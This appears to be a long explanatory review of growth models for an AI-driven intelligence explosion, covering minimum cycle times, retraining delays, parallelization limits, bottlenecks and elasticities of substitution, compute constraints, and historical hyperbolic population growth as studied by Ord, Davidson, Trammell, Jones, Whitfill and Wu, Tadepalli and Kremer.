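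Suppose A doubles in each cycle, and the first cycle takes a year. As AI systems take over more of the work, each cycle takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum cycle time, infinitely many cycles would fit into ten years, and A would reach a singularity. With a minimum of one month, cycles stop getting shorter after the 24th. By then a little over nine years have passed and A has grown 17-million-fold. From then on A doubles once a month, and at the ten-year mark it is about nine billion times its starting level.

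The order of the phases depends on where the limits lie. In this example, a ceiling at one million times the starting level would end growth during the acceleration, so the fast exponential would never appear. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best design that silicon chips or neural networks allow and a lack of training data about things people find hard to put into words. He warns against the common assumption that an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself.

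With diminishing returns of the kind in Jones's equation, A still rises without limit. A plateau therefore requires another effect that starts small and eventually cancels the growth. Ord suggests that the growing complexity of an AI system might do this well before the system is close to perfect.

### Overlapping loops and limited evidence

The theorem describes one loop, but an AI laboratory runs many overlapping loops at once. Overlap alone does not produce a singularity. If every improvement, whether to a chip or to a prompt, takes at least a day to affect further research, the speed of progress over the next day depends only on what already exists. A will therefore be finite tomorrow and, by the same reasoning, on every later day. Ord reaches the same conclusion for smooth equations in which the speed of progress depends on the level of A a fixed time earlier.

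The conclusion changes if even a small part of the feedback has no minimum delay and never runs out. Suppose a tenth of the feedback in dA/dt = 0.1A² is instant and the rest takes a year. The instant part, 0.01A², would by itself produce a singularity in year 100, and the delayed part can only make it happen sooner. The outcome therefore depends on whether the fastest loops can continue without help from the slow ones. Ord doubts they can. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may find some improvements, but he expects it to exhaust them soon if the underlying model stays the same. Fast loops would then give a burst of progress after each new model, and the time between models would set the long-run pace.

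Growth with a singularity and growth without one can be identical over a finite range. In the example where each cycle is 10% shorter than the last, the first 24 cycles are the same whether or not there is a minimum length, so the two cases could not be distinguished even with nine years of perfect data. Similarly, after cycles of 12, 6 and 3 months, the length could keep halving or stay at three months forever. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a coming singularity. He still thinks it is limited evidence for an explosion if doubling A more than doubles the speed of progress, and he suggests asking AI companies to report their generation times.

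*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Experts who disagree about an intelligence explosion also disagree about how AI research works, so they may interpret the same new data differently.

Ord's conclusion applies to measurements of the growth curve, but knowledge of the process behind the curve can establish more. If one necessary step cannot take less than a week, a singularity is impossible, even if every measurement so far shows acceleration. Ord's doubts about singularities rest on this kind of knowledge. A minimum cycle time may still offer little reassurance, because in the example a 17-million-fold increase came before cycles reached the minimum, and Ord points out that AI could be dangerous just by fitting ten years of ordinary progress into one.

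### The time needed to retrain AI models

Training is an obvious candidate for a step that takes some minimum time. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, treat it as a possible bottleneck because training a model from scratch takes months. A laboratory can use some improvements immediately, such as better prompts, but others benefit only the next model it trains. Davidson estimates the resulting delay in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought, its publisher, describes as a rough research note.

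Davidson's central estimate is that, once AI systems do all the research, software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. This corresponds to p = 1.2 in the power law, because the percentage growth rate rises as the fifth root of A. If the cycle includes a training step, the laboratory must also halve its training time to halve the whole cycle. One more doubling of efficiency is enough, because the laboratory can then train an equally capable model with half as much computation. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and p falls to about 1.17.

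The time to the singularity is inversely proportional to p − 1, so it becomes 20% longer. Retraining lengthens faster explosions by a larger factor. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, retraining lowers p from 2 to 1.5 and makes the explosion take twice as long.

In this calculation, retraining delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it, as long as training runs can keep getting shorter. Ord expects them to reach a minimum length. If their length halves with every six doublings of efficiency, a three-month run shrinks to one month after about ten doublings and to one day after about 39, which is roughly a 500-billion-fold gain in efficiency. On Davidson's central estimate, software could well reach a ceiling before training runs became that short.

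Davidson also built a spreadsheet model with a more abrupt start. It begins when the first AI system able to do all the research has just finished a 100-day training run and software efficiency already doubles about once a month, roughly ten times the early 2025 pace. The laboratory uses half of its computing power for research and half for continual retraining. In the comparison without retraining, all the computing power goes to research and every improvement takes effect at once.

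| Doublings of efficiency before the pace doubles | Equivalent p | Months to the singularity without retraining | With a first training run of 100 days | With a first training run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.23 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The rows also differ in their starting pace, which is fastest in the last row. Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days.

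These delays are much larger than 20% because, in the spreadsheet, research has sped up but training has not. Continual retraining also adds to a total that took 100 days to build up, so at first it hardly improves the model. The 20% figure assumes that AI systems take over research gradually and that the laboratory shortens its training runs along the way. If automation is more abrupt, the delay should be closer to the figures in the table.

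Davidson also leaves out improvements that need no retraining, and these could make an explosion much faster. In the 20% calculation, training begins only when research has finished, although in reality the two overlap. He assumes that a laboratory can divide the work of training among its chips well enough to finish a smaller computation sooner. If it cannot, retraining could cause a much longer delay.

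### The technology for dividing work

The same problem arises for research as a whole. A laboratory with a million digital researchers gains little if most of them have to wait for one another. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that standard growth models overlook this limit. In these models, with a duplication effect of λ = 0.5, for example, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times faster, and adding more researchers speeds it up without limit. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

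In Trammell's model, either research effort or "parallelization technology" limits progress, whichever is scarcer. Parallelization technology is what people and machines need to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as software that lets a team of AI agents work on the same project. Trammell thinks research effort has usually been scarcer. Automation could reverse this by increasing the number of researchers very quickly.

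He distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the conventional models still hold.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing endless acceleration.

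A simplified version, which is not Trammell's own, shows how these cases arise from the Jones equation. With automated research on fixed computing power, research effort is CA. Suppose the largest effort that anyone can use at once is bA^q, where b sets today's limit and q sets how quickly better technology raises it. Then

dA/dt = δ × (the smaller of CA and bA^q)^λ × A^(1−β)

While research effort is scarcer, the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β, as before. Once the limit on usable effort applies, p becomes 1 + qλ − β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, p is 1.2 without the limit. With the limit, p falls to 1.1 if q is 0.9, which delays the singularity, and to 1 if q is 0.8, which makes growth exponential. If q is 0.5, p is 0.7 and growth is slower than exponential.

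The limit may take effect only after a great deal of progress. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows by 10% a year at first, q is 0.8, and the largest usable effort is ten times the present effort. For 45 years, A follows the same path as in the model without a limit, which has a singularity in year 50. By year 45, A has risen 100,000-fold and is growing by 100% a year, and it keeps growing at that rate. This resembles Ord's acceleration followed by a fast exponential, although the cause here is a shortage of ways to divide work, not a minimum cycle length.

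Trammell gives two reasons why AI research cannot be split perfectly into parallel work. First, experiments and training runs contain computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. Second, researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. AI systems may coordinate much better than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and records immediately. Trammell therefore expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. In the simplified version, this jump raises b, which postpones the limit but leaves the eventual exponent unchanged.

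The model covers only growth in the number of researchers. Trammell notes that individual AI systems could also become better researchers, for example by developing better research taste (the ability to choose promising experiments). They could also become more varied, which matters because copies of one system share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

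*TasteVal* (2026) compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts. It measures taste as a multiplier on computing power, and estimates that the multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability. One set of parameters for the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model that Kokotajlo helped to build, implies about 8 points per doubling. Replacing that figure with 4.6 raises the share of simulations with a "taste-only singularity" from 51% to 88%. In a taste-only singularity, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last, which is a condition for superexponential growth. In Ord's terms, a true singularity would also require the generation time to shrink towards zero, and better taste does not shorten training runs or experiments.

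According to Trammell, researchers have barely studied how quickly parallelization technology improves. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how far investment can raise that size.

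A larger group also gets further and so meets harder problems. Its progress per agent would fall even if the agents divided the work perfectly. Comparing groups that do the same total amount of work could separate the two effects. If 1,000 agents achieve as much in one day as ten agents achieve in 100 days, the work divides well, and any slowdown that both groups share comes from rising difficulty. If the 1,000 agents achieve much less, the shortfall measures how much progress is lost by working at the same time.

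## Economic models with several inputs and bottlenecks

A laboratory that can't divide its work any further may still gain from faster chips or from revenue from its earlier products. Models with a single growing quantity can't represent these gains separately, so economists often track several quantities and ask how strongly each speeds up the others. Growth in a model with several quantities can explode even if each quantity would slow down alone, and it can stall because one quantity fails to keep up with the rest.

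### Two loops that explode only together

Let A be the level of technology and K the stock of machines, with

dA/dt = A^0.5 K^c

dK/dt = K^0.5 A^c

A and K both start at 1, and a unit of time is ten years, so both grow by 10% a year at first. If K never changed, A would grow as the square of time, and its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero. K would do the same if A never changed, so neither feedback loop can sustain exponential growth by itself.

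A and K stay equal because they start equal and follow matching equations. Replacing K with A gives dA/dt = A^(0.5+c), which is the power law with p = 0.5 + c. If c is 0.6, p is 1.1 and both quantities reach a singularity after 100 years. If c is 0.4, p is 0.9 and there is no singularity, but A still reaches about 1,000 times its starting level in 100 years. With c = 0.6, it reaches that level in 50 years.

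The outcome changes at c = 0.5 because a small gain grows as it passes around the loop between K and A when c is above that value, and shrinks when c is below it. With c = 0.6, a 1% increase in K allows A to rise by 1.2% before A's percentage growth rate drops back to its old value. That 1.2% increase in A then allows K to rise by 1.44%, more than the original 1%. With c = 0.4, the same 1% increase in K leads to a rise in K of only 0.64%.

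The exponents for c = 0.6 fit in a small grid:

| | 1% more A | 1% more K |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of A rises by | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Speed of K rises by | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Mathematicians call such a grid a matrix. If A and K both rise by 1%, both speeds rise by 1.1%, and this factor of 1.1 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, ρ. When the two cross-effects differ, A and K have to rise by different percentages for each one's speed to rise by the same multiple, ρ, of its own percentage rise. For example, if the effect of K on A is 0.9 and the effect of A on K is 0.3, A has to rise by 1.73% for every 1% rise in K, and ρ is 1.02.

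For any number of quantities that help one another in this way, growth reaches a singularity if ρ is above 1. The eigenvalue therefore does the job that p does in a single equation. With two quantities whose own exponents, a and b, are below 1, the condition becomes

cd > (1 − a)(1 − b)

where c and d are the two cross-effects. A weak effect in one direction can be enough if the effect in the other direction is strong, but if either is zero the two loops cannot explode together.

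### Machines bought with output

K may consist of machines that do no research themselves. Better technology yields extra output, which people use to buy more of these machines, and the machines then help to improve technology further. Whether a model explodes can depend on whether it holds such resources fixed or lets them grow.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, so the returns to research are 0.83. With a fixed stock of chips, C, the growth exponent is 0.9, so growth is slower than exponential. If the stock grows by 2% a year for reasons unrelated to AI, A eventually grows by 10% a year. If revenue from AI pays for the chips, and yearly purchases rise as the square root of AI output, CA, then ρ is 1.24 and growth reaches a singularity. Growth would still reach a singularity if purchases rose only as the fifth root of AI output.

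People who agree about how hard research is can still disagree about whether to expect an explosion, because they are considering different time periods. A fixed stock of chips is a reasonable assumption for a burst of software progress lasting a few months, since nobody can build a chip factory in that time. The assumption is less reasonable over decades, because a successful AI industry will buy more chips.

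### Spillovers between research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research sectors, starting from a growth model of the kind Jones proposed in 1995. Research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. For instance, better software may help engineers design chips, and better chips help programmers run more experiments. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

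Growth in the model becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. If each sector's progress follows a power law,

dAᵢ/dt = kᵢ × A₁^(eᵢ₁) × A₂^(eᵢ₂) × …

then the numbers eᵢⱼ form the matrix, and the condition is again that its largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. Depletion lowers a sector's own exponent. Spillovers and automation raise the exponents that link sectors, and the economic loop adds a row and a column for the resources that output pays for.

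Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and automating just 5% in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

Suppose, for example, that software research alone has an exponent of 0.98, just below the threshold of 1, and hardware research has one of 0.5. A 1% improvement in hardware speeds up software research by 0.5%. With 5% automation of hardware research, a 1% improvement in software might speed up hardware research by 0.05%. The product of these cross-effects is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Growth explodes because this exceeds the product of the two exponents' distances from 1, which is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. If software had an exponent of 0.9 instead, the second product would be 0.05, and 5% automation would not be enough. Slight automation elsewhere can therefore lead to explosive growth only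 if software research alone is already close to the threshold or past it.

The six-year figure also depends on how fast AI is improving at the start. In the one-equation model with p = 1.2, a singularity within six years requires an initial growth rate that would more than double A in a year. AI software may improve that quickly, but whole economies grow much more slowly.

The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it doesn't predict when, or whether, that will happen. It also assumes that the feedback stays strong all the way to the singularity. By Ord's argument, no model reaches a singularity if every path through its feedback has a minimum delay, so the simulation must leave out such delays. The six-year result is best read as an indication of how quickly growth could accelerate under these assumptions.

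### Amdahl's law and the elasticity of substitution

Multiplying several inputs together, as in the power laws above, implies that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If the exponent on machines were 0.5, a million times as many machines would speed up research a thousandfold, even with the same number of people. Many people doubt this, because some steps in research seem both necessary and hard to accelerate.

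Amdahl's law gives the simplest version of the objection. If a share u of the work keeps its old speed and the rest becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / (u + (1 − u)/s)

times as fast. Suppose u is 10%. Making the other 90% ten times as fast speeds up the whole project 5.3 times, and making it a hundred times as fast gives 9.2. Even if the 90% took no time at all, the project would be only ten times as fast.

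Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied a similar idea to the economics of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They drew on William Baumol's "cost disease", the tendency of spending to shift towards activities whose productivity rises slowly. For example, as machines make manufactured goods cheaper, a larger share of income goes to services that still take as many hours of work as before. Aghion and colleagues conclude that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth, however good we become at everything else.

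The severity of this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between different kinds of work. σ is the percentage by which a buyer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1, since one can replace the other fairly easily, and complements if σ is below 1, like a car's engine and its wheels.

The usual formula for combining machines, X, with people, L, when both have equal weight, is

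R = [½X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table starts with X = L = 1 and increases only the machines.

| σ | Output with 1,000 times as many machines | Output with a million times as many | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | 250,500 | no limit |

If σ is below 1 and the number of people is fixed, output has a ceiling. In a feedback loop, better technology would keep increasing the number of machines, but eventually the extra machines would hardly speed up research. The growth exponent would then fall back towards 1 − β, its value without automation.

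The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. It is twice the starting output at σ = 0.5 and 512 times at σ = 0.9. An elasticity just below 1 therefore rules out a singularity but still allows a very large burst of growth.

### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies many of these models, calls such hard-to-replace tasks weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the history of American industry to study how much automation matters when tasks are complements. They find that the productivity of machines at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. Over thirty years, a 3-point gap multiplies the productivity of machines relative to people by about 2.4. In their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

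Jones and Tonetti found that about half of past economic growth came from automation, according to a summary in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which reports on a talk at Princeton. They state that their estimate assumes the tasks people automate next are on average those with the highest labour costs. The figures are also provisional. The February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), gave the advantage of machines as 5 points or more, using a slightly different comparison.

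Weak links, the tasks that limit overall output, considerably slow the effect of AI. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster economic growth requires automating the vast majority of these tasks. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Forecasts based on this view vary widely with the assumed speed of automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes Jones and Tonetti as finding that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. But in their fastest scenario, where everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, economic growth rises to 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects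 at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier.

In these forecasts, weak links delay an explosion but do not necessarily prevent it. An economist who expects slow growth until 2100 and an AI researcher who expects an explosion within ten years may both accept that tasks are complements. Much of their disagreement is about how soon machines will do the remaining tasks.

### Benjamin Jones's model of research tasks

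The limits on a whole economy need not apply to research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) asks how much faster a single research field with a fixed budget, such as cancer drugs or software design, would progress if AI suddenly improved. The answer depends on the share of research tasks that machines perform, how productive the machines are at those tasks, and how strongly the other tasks hold back progress.

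He measures the strength of the bottlenecks by an exponent, θ, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − θ). At θ = −1 the elasticity is 0.5, and overall output is the harmonic mean of the outputs of the individual tasks. Amdahl's law also uses the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest of the values being averaged. If two equally weighted tasks each start with an output of 1, their mean is 1, and it rises only towards 2 as the output of one task grows without limit.

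The table gives his results for θ = −1, with machines and other non-labour inputs accounting for a third of the research budget. In the rows about machines taking over human tasks, machines start out performing half of all research tasks.

| Change in AI | Progress becomes faster by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at all tasks they now perform | 2.25 |
| Only half of those machine tasks benefit, because the rest need telescopes, centrifuges and the like | 1.44 |
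| Machines take over every human task, at their present average productivity | 2.25 |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

In this model, progress speeds up little if AI is extremely intelligent but can do only a narrow set of tasks, or if mediocre machines automate a broad set. For progress to become ten times as fast, AI has to take over about half of the tasks that people now do, however good it is at them. If it takes over 60% of those tasks, machines would have to become roughly 100 times as productive to reach that speed, and if it takes over 80%, only about ten times.

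Benjamin Jones's limits on how much research can speed up are higher than those from Amdahl's law, because a research manager can move money between tasks. If machines account for 90% of spending and become infinitely productive, their tasks cost nothing, and the laboratory can spend ten times as much on the remaining work. Progress becomes 100 times as fast. It speeds up tenfold because the machines' tasks no longer slow it down, and tenfold again because each remaining task gets ten times the resources. The second gain occurs only if extra money can speed up the remaining tasks. Extra money can't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years, so Amdahl's tenfold limit applies in that case.

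As evidence that bottlenecks are strong, Jones cites estimates that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor made for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found θ below zero in every field, with a value near −1 in the middle of the range. But those estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so they may not hold for a mixture of people and machines. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This example fits tools that do one task, but his own model shows that it is less relevant to AI systems that might do most tasks.

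Benjamin Jones expects AI to speed up research much more in some fields than in others. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, very capable AI could speed up progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, experiments take up much of the work, so the gain may be modest. Even large gains in many fields might add less to economic growth than one would expect, because the economy depends on many kinds of technology, and those that improve slowly hold back the total. He calls this a "double bottleneck".

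The model gives the immediate gain from an improvement in AI and leaves out any feedback from faster research to better AI. If further progress gets harder, the long-run gain will be smaller than the immediate one. But if the field is AI research itself, faster progress will also increase the number of tasks AI can do, which will raise the ceilings.

### Computing power for AI experiments

AI research is mostly thinking and programming, but it also requires experiments on large numbers of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether extra research labour can replace those experiments. Better researchers might design experiments more carefully, or learn what they need from smaller ones. But ideas may eventually need to be tested on a model close to the size of the largest in use.

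In their model, AI systems can do everything that human researchers do, while the stocks of chips stay fixed. Research effort combines labour with computing power for experiments. In the notation used so far, the condition for an explosion depends on σ as follows:

- If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ to exceed β, as if computing power did not matter.
- If σ equals 1, it requires (1 − γ)λ to exceed β, where γ is the weight of computing power in research.
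- If σ is below 1, it requires β to be negative, so that each percentage gain makes the next one easier.

For example, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, p is 1.1 if σ is above 1, but 0.95 if σ equals 1 and γ is 0.3. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

One estimate of σ uses data on four AI developers, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024. There are 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a cost-minimising firm will use σ% more computing power per employee. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the firms came to use far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that labour and computing power are strong substitutes.

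An alternative specification counts experiments at the scale of the largest models instead of raw computing power. If a laboratory has ten times the chips but its largest model also takes ten times the computation to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. The estimated elasticity then falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

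The estimates conflict because the price of a unit of computation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of computation, and research computation grows 380-fold with the same number of staff, then firms have responded strongly to the lower price, and σ for computation and labour is 2.58. But if the largest training runs also grow 380-fold, each frontier experiment costs 38 times as much relative to wages, and firms still run the same number. They have not replaced any experiments with labour, so σ for experiments and labour is zero.

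Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computation by firm and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. The assumption matters most for the frontier version, because it fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. Once the regression controls for training computation, nearly all the remaining variation comes from the number of employees. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

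The baseline estimate of σ drops to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power in a different way. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the threshold in their theory is 1, and the baseline is above it while the new estimate is below. The practical difference may be smaller than the theoretical one. With equal weights on labour and computing power, research effort can rise more than 250-fold before it reaches its ceiling if σ = 0.89, but can only double if σ = 0.5.

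The frontier specification would also be too pessimistic if AI systems learned to extrapolate better from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this and show that it does not affect the condition if it stays constant. If the factor rose as AI improved, though, the same chips would support a growing number of useful experiments. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, presents a 2026 model in which experiments, training and the running of AI systems are separate possible limits.

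### A human share that keeps shrinking

Amdahl's law gives a fixed ceiling on speedup because it assumes that a fixed share of the work cannot be sped up. If that share keeps shrinking, the ceiling keeps rising, from tenfold at 10% to twentyfold at 5% and a hundredfold at 1%. Bottlenecks then do not prevent an explosion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, as Davidson and colleagues find in their network model.

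Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how fast AI research on a fixed stock of chips needs to be. He objects to models in which enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a strong one, because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do only some research tasks, and adding more copies does not enable it to do the others.

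As technology A improves, two things happen. The efficiency of AI systems at the tasks they can do rises as A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do falls as A^(−μ). Research tasks are complements, with an elasticity σ below 1. The growth exponent eventually becomes

p = 1 − β + λ × (the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ))

If η is 1 and the human share falls fast enough, p equals 1 + λ − β, the exponent for fully automated research, even though humans always do some of the tasks. Suppose λ = 0.5, β = 0.4 and σ = 0.5. If the human share halves every time A grows fourfold, p is 1.1, and A becomes infinite in finite time. If it halves every time A grows tenfold, p is 0.9, and growth is slower than exponential.

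Fast automation cannot make up for slow efficiency gains, or vice versa. If AI systems become more efficient but take over few new tasks, the tasks still done by humans limit overall progress. If they take over new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and total digital labour does not grow.

Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share is shrinking from METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. He assumes that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He counts a little under half of the growth in horizons, because only part of it comes from better software.

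Tadepalli expresses both conditions as returns to research, which must exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for the automated share and 1.07 for efficiency. These estimates are highly uncertain. In simulations that vary all the inputs, both conditions hold in 49% of cases. In another 37%, automation is fast enough but efficiency improves too slowly, and in 7% the reverse is true. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

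These results weaken the argument from human bottlenecks, but they depend on extending a trend well beyond the data. Each doubling of the horizon has to automate the same fraction of the remaining tasks. Those tasks include projects much longer than any METR has timed, and some, such as choosing a research goal, may have no natural length. If automation stopped with 1% of tasks left to people, p would eventually fall to 1 − β. Before that, with σ = 0.5, research effort could still rise to as much as 10,000 times what the people could achieve alone.

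Tadepalli's model also counts the chips that run AI researchers but not those needed for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate is right, a laboratory could automate every human task and still have to wait for experiments. An explosion would then depend on the economic loop. Suppose research effort is proportional to the stock of chips, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4. With a fixed stock, p = 0.6. If yearly chip purchases rise as the square root of AI output, ρ is 1.05 and growth explodes. If they rise as the cube root, ρ is 0.90 and growth does not explode. Even in the explosive case, the rate at which manufacturers can build chips and power stations can supply electricity for them would limit progress, probably to a much slower pace than software alone would allow.

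## Long-run records of population, output and science

Before computer chips existed, a similar feedback loop linked output and research through population growth. Better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas for improving farming. If that loop was strong enough, world population should have grown hyperbolically, and for much of history it roughly did.

### The doomsday equation

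Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot based their 1960 curve on an argument about communication. In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. People can talk to one another, so they may form a coalition against nature that becomes more effective as it grows. The three engineers let the growth rate rise as a power of population and fitted the equation to 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958. Their best fit corresponds to p = 2.01, with a typical error of about 7%. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date of the singularity to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

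For several decades, population kept up with the formula's predictions. The formula gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that population was still above the prediction in 1994. It fell below the prediction around 2000, as *End of the world in 2026?* points out, and the gap then widened quickly. The formula gives 11 billion people for 2010, 27 billion for 2020 and about 205 billion for the start of 2026, when there were a little over 8 billion. It also implies growth of 14% a year by 2020, when population was growing by about 1%.

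### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied the economic model that von Foerster and his colleagues lacked. Like Romer, he starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once, so a larger population has more potential inventors without needing more inventions per person.

Let N be population, A the level of technology and h the share of output that goes to landowners. The amount of land is fixed, so

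output = A N^(1−h)

and income per person is A N^(−h), which falls as more people share the land. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows whenever income is above a certain level and shrinks whenever it is below. Income therefore stays at that level, and population rises in proportion to A^(1/h). If h is a third, technology that is 10% better feeds 33% more people, none of them any richer.

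If each person has the same chance of inventing something, and each invention improves technology by a percentage, then dA/dt = gNA, where g is research productivity per person. Population grows 1/h times as fast as technology in percentage terms, so

dN/dt = (g/h) N²

This is the power law with p = 2, so the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, as von Foerster and his colleagues had found.

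Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates that go back a million years. In his simplest regression, each additional billion people raises annual population growth by 0.52 percentage points. The table compares some of his data with that rule.

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Annual growth in the data | Annual growth under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005% | 0.002% |
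| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The rule describes the long rise in growth fairly well, but it misses a pause in that rise of about two thousand years. Population increased fivefold between 1000 BC and AD 1000, but after the first five centuries of that period it never grew faster than it had during them. Kremer finds a clear statistical relationship over most of the record, though in some versions of his tests it weakens after disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests.

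He also considers whether technology could have accelerated by itself, with population only responding to it. If h is one third, dA/dt would then have to rise as the fourth power of A. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, so its proportional growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it did not.

With Jones's equation for research in place of the simple one, the growth exponent for population becomes

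p = 1 + λ − hβ

The depletion effect matters much less in Kremer's loop than in automated research on fixed computing power, where p = 1 + λ − β. A 1% gain in efficiency provides 1% more digital researchers, but a 1% gain in farming technology provides 3% more people if h is a third. Population growth can then be hyperbolic whenever the returns to research, λ/β, are above a third, whereas automated research needs returns above 1 for hyperbolic growth. Past hyperbolic population growth is therefore poor evidence that the returns to AI research would be above 1.

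### Regions cut off after the ice age

World population and technology rose together, so it is hard to tell from a single history which caused which. Kremer compared several regions that had been isolated from each other, which is closer to an experiment. Rising seas flooded the land bridges between them at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, and they had almost no contact until about 1500. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

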